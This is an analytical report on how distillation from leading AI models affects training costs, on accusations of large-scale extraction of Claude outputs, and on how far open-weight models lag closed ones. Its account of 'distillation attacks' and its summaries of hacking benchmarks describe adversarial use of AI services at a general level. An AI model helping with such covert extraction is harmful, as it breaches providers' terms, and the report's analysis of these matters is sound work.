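A follower's accounts don't show how much it saves by training on a leader's outputs. Suppose a follower matches an older closed model with a tenth of the training compute. If it did so using published methods, other developers can do the same and the leader can't stop them. But if it also needed millions of answers from the leader's model, part of the saving comes from compute that the leader paid for. The follower's low compute is then weaker evidence that methods spread freely, and the leader can restrict access to its model's answers.

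### Ways of learning from a stronger model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program then picks one. In strict distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce all the probabilities of a "teacher" model. If the teacher gives one word 60% and a synonym 30%, the student learns that both fit, whereas it would see only one of them in a finished text. Developers have these probabilities for their own models and for any open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually get little more than the finished text.

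Most of what people now call distillation is training one model on text that another model wrote. A follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce the same answers. Leaders also use their own large models this way to train smaller ones that cost less to run.

A strong model can also grade another model's work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward score for every attempt. A simple program can check the answer to a maths problem but can't judge the quality of a research report, which a strong model can score against a list of criteria. A strong model can also remove bad examples from a dataset or write new problems for the student to practise on. The student never copies the teacher's wording in these uses, so outsiders are less likely to notice the teacher's influence.

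### Savings measured so far

Some of the clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek's own models. After training R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to reason. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples totalled roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports the results on MATH, GPQA's science questions and AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

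| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The extra training took very little compute. One pass through 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

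6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 0.02% of V3's pre-training. Writing the examples with R1 would have taken about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or perhaps twice that with attention included. A developer that already has a good base model can therefore add much of a teacher's reasoning ability almost for free.

Training the base model still takes a lot of compute. If Alibaba trained all these sizes on the same 18 trillion tokens as its 72-billion-parameter model, the 32B base took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3. The student built on it would then have saved no pre-training compute compared with R1, and it scored lower on all three tests, although it needs far less memory to run. The 7B base would have taken less than a quarter of V3's compute. Its student came within 5 points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score is only about 9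 points above what guessing among four answers would give.

Anson Ho compared the students with models that had reached similar scores without distillation. The students needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. He finds the size of this gap suspicious, and it suggests that the MATH figure is a poor measure of general ability. He also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. This would help explain the GPQA results, since small models can store fewer facts.

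*The Distillation Game* (2026) found a similar contrast between easy and hard problems. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on written reasoning from a closed model (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training only on questions and their answers, and 52% to 55% after training on a closed model's reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers, and only 12.1% to 16.3% after training on a closed model's reasoning. The 0.8% starting score on GSM8K suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format at first, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

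For evidence on broader ability, Ho asked how much a developer could save while keeping about 95% of the original performance across many subjects. One of his examples is Olmo 3, from the project Nathan Lambert works on, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

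His other example is OpenAI's mini models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho admits that this comparison is generous to the small models, because they do much worse on some benchmarks. The two examples also involve different savings, one in training text and the other in model size.

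From this he tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold while preserving broad ability, though probably not ten-fold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. The several-fold estimate seems reasonable given the evidence, but neither example isolates the effect of training on a competitor's outputs.

### Accusations and responses

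OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling from the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using those models to build competing products. According to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*, DeepSeek didn't respond to reporters' emails. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. In the memo, as quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories.

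Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. The token counts below use Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Ho also uses.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Implied tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
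|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's total is by far the smallest, at an implied 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to teach the Qwen models. That is enough to improve some skills but would not explain the low cost of V3's pre-training, which used 14.8 trillion tokens. MiniMax's total is much larger, and Lambert thinks data on that scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But Anthropic can only count what it detected on its own service, so the totals leave out anything the companies collected from other leaders.

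Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from account data and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It also says it caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims because the evidence is in Anthropic's private records. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, as Amodei did when he wrote about V3's cost.

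The alleged volume has since grown. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic may have counted these messages differently from the earlier exchanges, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

Chinese officials defended distillation at talks in Chengdu in July as a standard way of developing AI, according to an American official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American measures as a new round of technology controls that reflects unease about China's open models.

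ByteDance has reportedly stopped distilling from outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from doing so. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude's abilities could narrow the gap but would make overtaking hard. Another report said the motive was to avoid angering the White House.

The American government began to respond in April 2026. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to list the organisations responsible and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.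 The Next Web notes that the memo is a non-binding policy statement. In it, Kratsios told federal departments to share intelligence with AI companies and help them strengthen their defences, but he announced no sanctions. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

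Anthropic claims that the three companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The case for this rests partly on leaders' growing use of reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American companies devote more than half their computing resources to work related to it, up from 5% in early 2024. A model learning this way may need many failed attempts before it finds a good solution, and a follower that trains on the solution can skip some of those attempts.

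The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, also argues that American models' answers help at every stage of training, and that once one Chinese developer's model has improved this way, other developers can distil from it. If that is right, counting only a company's own requests to Claude understates how much the company has gained from Claude.

Lambert and Brand think distillation explains much less of the catch-up, and matters less than it used to. In earlier generations of models, a follower could get very close to the leaders by training on, say, a million transcripts of a leader's model doing tasks. Today such transcripts mainly give a model a starting point in a new kind of work. The follower must then run large-scale reinforcement learning on its own model, which produces most of the strong capabilities. Ho agrees that followers probably still need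 to build practice environments and do this training themselves.

The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful because followers can have the leaders' best models grade each attempt. Lambert objects that this would be far too slow and expensive. He recalls a final run at Thinking Machines Lab that involved 20 to 40 million attempts. Even if DeepSeek had used all its 150,000 alleged exchanges for grading, they would have covered less than 1% of the attempts in a run that size. However, DeepSeek could have used the grades to train its own cheaper grader, which would have made a small number of them more useful.

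The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert, the best open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried replacing its answers with those of stronger models, but the models trained on them were no better, and the researchers don't know why. Lambert isn't sure that even unlimited access to Claude's reasoning would make an OLMo model smarter.

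Lambert and Brand also point out that if distillation were enough, any developer could match Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM models by training on their outputs. Nobody has matched them that easily. This is a good argument that followers do more than copy, but distillation could still save a skilled follower several months.

Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. They have probably been trained on some of those models' answers, but this is weak evidence of the heavy copying that many people infer from it. Brand explains that a model learns its manners and personality early in post-training, when developers train it on example answers, so the name it gives reveals little about how it acquired its abilities. Ho is similarly unsure what to conclude from studies that infer models' ancestry from the words they tend to use, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have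 been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which puts the gap at three to six months. Lambert and Brand accept that training on samples from a leader's model can advance a follower by a few months in a specific domain. The two views differ mainly over whether the gain is general or limited to certain kinds of work.

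Khan's estimate also fits Ho's. At a catch-up rate of tenfold a year, three to six months correspond to a factor of about 1.8 to 3.2 in compute, around the low end of "several-fold". But both are informed guesses rather than measurements, even though they agree. Anthropic has suggested a larger effect, arguing that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against both distillation and the evasion of export controls. That figure combines the effects of two policies, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

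Brand describes the experiment that would settle how much training on a leader's outputs contributes. A developer would train two versions of a model in the same way, except that one would learn from the latest Claude's answers and the other from those of an open-weight model two generations old. He doubts that anyone will publish such a comparison, because a company would have to reveal how it obtained Claude's answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models further.

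The leaders' new defences may provide a rougher test. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue, though it doesn't claim the reduction will last. If Khan is right and the defences hold, the next open-weight models should arrive noticeably later. But the result would be hard to interpret, because followers can go on using the answers they have already collected, and the tighter limits on chip exports that America announced in November 2026 could delay the same models.

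### Whether to count distilled models

Researchers who estimate the yearly fall in training compute must decide how to treat distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of the main analysis in their 2025 benchmark paper. They wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute in its final training run, and a distilled model's capability also depends on the compute that went into its teacher.

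The MIRI author kept models trained on other models' outputs in the analysis, arguing that catch-up is about what a developer can achieve with everything now available, including other developers' models. Existing models will normally help train later ones, by writing data or assisting with research. The author allows for exceptions when a leader cuts off access, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees.

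Leaving distilled models out is also hard, because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a leading model when it came out, from GPT-4.5. Many recent models were also trained on some machine-written text, and there is no obvious threshold for how much makes a model distilled.

They therefore repeated the analysis with distilled models included, which also let them use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family when estimating how capability rises with compute. The yearly fall was about fivefold, compared with sixfold in the main analysis, a difference well within the uncertainty of both. Including distilled models probably mattered little because their estimate is based on the most capable models of each period, and few of those are small distilled models. It should matter more for MIRI's estimate, which is based on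 the models that used the least compute to reach each score, because distilled models are more likely to be among them.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later a follower matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP by training on the leader's outputs. Without those outputs, the follower would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If we count the distilled model, the compute needed to match the leader fell tenfold in a year, but better methods and data account for only about 3.3-fold of that. The leader's outputs account for the other factor of three.

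The tenfold figure is the right one for forecasting when followers will catch up, as long as they can get the leader's outputs. If leaders cut off access, followers would fall back towards the slower rate, but only for capabilities that no open-weight model has reached. Once an open-weight model has a capability, anybody can download that model and train another on its full output probabilities, and the original leader can't prevent it.

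## How far behind open-weight models have been

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for major open-weight models released since mid-2024, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

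Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. No open-weight model had done better by 3 December, when Raschka wrote, so the best open-weight model was by then 93 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. If a new open-weight record arrives every two months, the lag averaged over all days will be about a month longer than the lag at release.

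Neither number depends on how far the leader has advanced since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December, but either lag in days would be the same if it had reached 500.

The result also depends on which open-weight models are counted. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. People who need a model that runs on a consumer graphics card wait longer, up to a year according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

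### Measurements since 2025

Epoch AI has measured the general lag between open-weight and closed models twice, using its capability index, the ECI. In October 2025, it compared the dates on which each type of model first reached a given score, and found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on each day of the year so far and found the last date on which that model would have matched the best closed one. The gap averaged four months.

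Epoch AI's average of four months is a low estimate, even on its own data, because it used a lenient test for whether an open-weight model had drawn level with a closed one. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as level if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it was probably worse. Requiring a higher score would have raised the average to six months. The average difference was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

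The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

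Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That length had also been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks roughly half as long as closed models could.

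The table also includes Cloutier and colleagues' result for the agentic era and two analyses by the WeirdML team. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), the newer of the two, covers 17 benchmarks.

| Date | Source | Index or test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | WeirdML | Over 11 months, still open |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
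| December 2025 | AISI | Other organisations' data | 4–8 months |
| 2026 | The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
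| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Four agentic benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity version of ECI | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the results differ

The estimated lag can differ by a year depending on the benchmark. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which implies no lag. On Raschka's index, it was 71 days behind. On WeirdML, it was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

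Estimates for DeepSeek-R1 differ in the same way. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and R1. Cloutier and colleagues date the catch-up to R1's May 2025 update, because the original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview on the benchmarks they chose. On WeirdML, even the updated R1 still trailed o1-preview, and three other Chinese models released that summer only matched DeepSeek.

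WeirdML may show larger gaps because its tasks are unlike those that developers train for. A model must study an unfamiliar dataset and write working code for it, and the test data is private. But WeirdML is only one benchmark with 19 tasks, and the conclusions drawn from it were presented as tentative.

Their 2026 analysis gives better evidence on private benchmarks, where the lag was almost twice as long as on public ones. For each benchmark, the team set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each score and the first open-weight model doing so. About 110 of these intervals remained after a check for missing models, which Claude Opus 4.7 carried out and the team partly overruled.

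The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more to public tests, or don't fully remove test questions from the training data. Epoch AI accepts that this may make its estimates of the lag too low. The WeirdML team speculates that the lag in real work is even longer than private tests indicate, because leading developers have more customers to learn from.

Some of the lag measured on private benchmarks could be an artefact of testing, though. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private benchmark. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score by luck. All three make the lag look longer, so the true difference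 in lag between public and private tests is probably smaller than the measured one.

Release dates are another source of error. The measured lag is the time between public releases, but how far a follower trails in know-how depends on when each developer finished its model. If a leader holds a finished model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and a follower holds its own back for two, the follower finished five months further behind than the measured lag. Leaders also keep some models private, and no index can include those.

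Followers have also begun to delay releasing their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service before anyone could download it, and NDTV reports that it topped a coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. The lag is shorter when measured to a model's launch than to the release of its weights. The launch is the better date for judging how fast a developer caught up, but only the release of the weights matters to someone who wants to run the model privately.

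General scores can also hide a long lag in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well it could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Those models may have been newer than the one Kimi K3 matched on the general index, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed models.

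Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the length of the task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also uses simulated company networks, including one where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not led the field.

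AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such tests. The results also can't be used to tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If the cause was planning, open-weight models may also be further behind on other long tasks, and the short questions in many general benchmarks wouldn't measure that gap.

### The theory of cycles

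If Cloutier and colleagues are right about their three eras, the lag widens each time a leader jumps ahead and narrows as competitors copy the new method. In the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 on their benchmarks against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and in December DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, which they count as matching it. By then, OpenAI had started the next era with o1-preview.

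Measurements over time fit this pattern fairly well. Epoch AI found that the gap closed completely in mid-2024 and reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On Raschka's index, the lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that catch-up time halves with each era. It fell by nearly half, from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agentic era, only if the agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days (about 4.3 months), as Raschka's index implies, catching up was no faster in the agentic era than in the reasoning era.

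Leaders also release models more often now. In the reasoning era, OpenAI and the other leaders released one every 120 days on average, so a lag of 8.5 months equaled about two releases. In the agentic era, the average was 51 days, so a lag of 4.8 months equaled about three. Counted in releases, a follower that matched the first model of the agentic era was further behind the newest model than a follower that did the same in the reasoning era.

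*How far behind are open models?* conflicts more directly with the halving claim. It found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, around R1's release, and had grown since on both public and private benchmarks. Part of that growth probably comes from dating each interval to the day an open-weight model closes it. R1 quickly passed some of the scores o1-preview had reached, which produced short intervals in January 2025. The harder scores entered the data as long intervals only when later models passed them. If open-weight models were slowly catching up after one big jump by closed models, the lag would therefore appear to grow for a while. The continued growth into 2026 is harder to explain this way.

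The theory is also hard to refute, because its eras and their benchmarks were chosen after the fact. Cybersecurity offers a fairer test. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. If the theory is right, open-weight models' lag on hacking tasks should grow and then shrink. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of AISI's July range, which is consistent with growth, but the two organisations use different tests.

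### Whether the lag is shrinking

The best evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from AISI, which measured it at 6 to 10 months and later at 4 to 7. One organisation made both measurements, but they cover only hacking, and the later range comes from two models. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5, or by about a third.

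Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap rose instead, from three months to four. This is not evidence that the gap grew, because the first estimate's interval already included four months and the method changed between the two estimates. Across Raschka's four leading models, the gap rose and then fell, but one unusually good or late release could reverse either change.

Since mid-2024, open-weight models have mostly been two to six months behind closed models on general public benchmarks, with no clear trend. On private benchmarks, the lag has been longer and may have grown. The data can't show a change of a month or two, because the estimates shift by that much depending on when Epoch AI counts two models as level. If the lag were halving every year on all kinds of work, the data would probably show it, and they don't.

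## What efficiency trends imply for the lag

Efficiency can improve quickly for years without bringing open-weight models any closer to the leader, because better methods also let the leader do more with its larger budget. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of developer.

A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary developer spends a moderate amount without trying to lead, and an individual or university group spends very little. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can do so first, then the secondary developer, and finally the individual or university group. By then, the large investor has trained models well beyond Capability X.

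In the example, every developer's spending stays constant, all benefit equally from better efficiency, and each can use only the models it trains itself. Under these assumptions, the developer with the largest budget always reaches a new capability first, however fast efficiency improves.

Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions. Leaders' spending has grown. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep some methods private, and several large companies design their own chips. These trends extend the leaders' advantage. Relaxing the third assumption helps followers, because when a developer publishes a model's parameters, others don't have to pay to train it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including most dangerous ones, but they allow for exceptions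 in specialised fields such as biology, where the first AlphaFold used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

This argument about the order of arrival holds as long as performance keeps rising with budget. But the paper's curves are only illustrative, so we can't use them to work out whether the secondary developer arrives six months or six years after the leader.

### A formula for the lag

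The model below is this report's own, and it puts a number on that wait. Suppose a leader trains a model with compute *C*. On the same date, a follower has only *C*/*R*, where *R* is the compute gap. Four other quantities matter:

- *s* is the factor by which both developers' training compute grows each year.
- *g* is the factor by which better methods and data raise everyone's efficiency each year.
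- *d* is the diffusion delay in years, so the follower always works with methods that are *d* years old.
- *m* is the factor by which training on the leader's outputs cuts the compute the follower needs.

After *L* years, the follower's compute has grown to (*C*/*R*) · *s*ᴸ. Its methods are better than those behind the leader's model by *L* − *d* years of progress. It matches that model when

(*C*/*R*) · *s*ᴸ · *g*ᴸ⁻ᵈ · *m* = *C*.

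Taking natural logarithms and solving for *L* gives the lag:

*L* = [ln(*R*/*m*) + *d* · ln *g*] / [ln *s* + ln *g*].

The numerator is the follower's disadvantage, which is the part of the compute gap that the leader's outputs don't make up for, plus the efficiency the follower loses by using old methods. The denominator is the rate at which the follower reduces this disadvantage as its compute grows and its methods improve.

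If *m* is greater than one, *g* must exclude savings from distillation, or they will be counted twice. Many measured catch-up rates include those savings. Measured rates also reflect the time methods took to reach the cheapest developer, so anyone using one should set *m* to one and *d* to zero.

The table shows results for a tenfold compute gap. Most are based on compute growing fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which training compute grew between 2010 and 2022.

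| Compute growth *s* | Efficiency growth *g* | Diffusion delay *d* | Saving from outputs *m* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | None | 1 | 10 months |
| 5 | 10 | None | 1 | 7 months |
| 5 | 20 | None | 1 | 6 months |
| 5 | 10 | 3 months | 1 | 9 months |
| 5 | 10 | 3 months | 3 | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 10 | None | 1 | 12 months |

### Short lags without convergence

The formula doesn't include the date, so the lag stays constant if the inputs do. A follower that is seven months behind now would then still be seven months behind in 2030.

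This helps explain a puzzle raised by Lambert (2026) in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He thought the lag was holding steady at about six months, although he and many other experts had expected the leading American laboratories' much greater resources to lengthen it. He wondered whether this was because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. The formula also uses the logarithm of the compute gap. With tenfold efficiency growth and no delay or distillation, increasing the compute gap from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the lag, from seven months to 14.

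As the rate of progress *g* rises, the lag approaches the diffusion delay *d*. However fast progress is, a follower can't use a method before learning it, so the diffusion delay eventually matters more than the compute gap. If distillation covered almost the whole compute gap, the lag could be shorter than *d*, and faster progress would then lengthen it slightly.

Faster progress can also shorten the lag while the leader pulls further ahead in effective compute. Without distillation, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's is *R* · *g*ᵈ. With a tenfold compute gap and a three-month delay, raising *g* from 3 to 20 cuts the lag from about 11 months to eight but increases this ratio from 13 to 21. Customers waiting for a particular capability in an open-weight model would get it sooner, but the best open-weight model at any given time would compare less well with the best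 closed one.

### Where the formula fails

The formula doesn't hold for methods whose savings depend on scale, because no single *g* applies to both developers. Savings that appear only in the leader's larger runs don't shorten the follower's wait, so a rate of progress measured at the frontier would underestimate the lag.

In the extreme case, recent methods would save no compute at the follower's scale, and *g* would be one for the follower. It could then match the leader's model only by using ten times as much compute, which would take about 17 months to reach at fivefold growth a year. Measured lags on general benchmarks are mostly much shorter, so developers with less compute must be getting at least some of the recent gains, unless distillation explains nearly all of the catching up.

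The formula also assumes that leader and follower are equally skilled once the delay is over. Epoch AI's estimates for two models cast doubt on this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0 on the ECI and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's update to R1, released three months later, scores 142.2 and took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, three months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8. The rest of the difference could come from distillation, greater skill at DeepSeek, a less efficient design at Anthropic, or errors in the estimates.

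Measured lags start from a model's release, so they are shorter than lags calculated with the formula if leaders hold back finished models for longer than followers do.

### How large the compute gap is

The tenfold gap is commonly cited because of a comparison in Epoch AI's April 2026 essay. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. But the two Chinese companies train their models separately. If their published part-year spending is scaled up to a full year, Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Zhipu and 28 times as much as MiniMax. These figures include compute used to serve customers, not just to train models.

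The compute used in individual training runs fits the formula better. The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates, but those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
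| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 took about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released two weeks earlier. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much as Qwen3-235B, but it scored lower than GPT-5, so its compute is a poor measure of how much a leading model needed. The estimates for 2026 are less complete. Epoch AI gives no compute estimates for the closed models that were current when Kimi K2.5 came out. GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but it was released almost six months earlier.

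Spending on final runs suggests a somewhat larger gap. Based on the shares Denain and Wu estimated, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on final runs in a year as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Zhipu. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the difference in total computing resources at a factor of 10 to 100, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Ten is therefore a reasonable value of *R* for training runs, but probably a little low. An *R* of 20 would add about two months to the seven-month case.

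Fivefold annual compute growth looks too high for recent years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply that the compute used for OpenAI's flagship models grew only 1.6-fold a year. The company had moved effort into post-training and used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to pre-train V4-Pro as it had for V3 up to a year and a half earlier, which implies growth of at least twofold a year. With 2.5-fold growth instead of fivefold, the lag in the seven-month case becomes eight and a half months.

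### Which inputs give three to four months

Epoch AI's two estimates of the general lag are three and four months. With a tenfold compute gap, efficiency gains alone can't plausibly produce such a short lag. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and methods spread immediately, a four-month lag requires efficiency to grow 400-fold a year, and a three-month lag requires 4,000-fold growth. Even the 60-fold annual rate in the MIRI post's title would give a lag of five and a half months.

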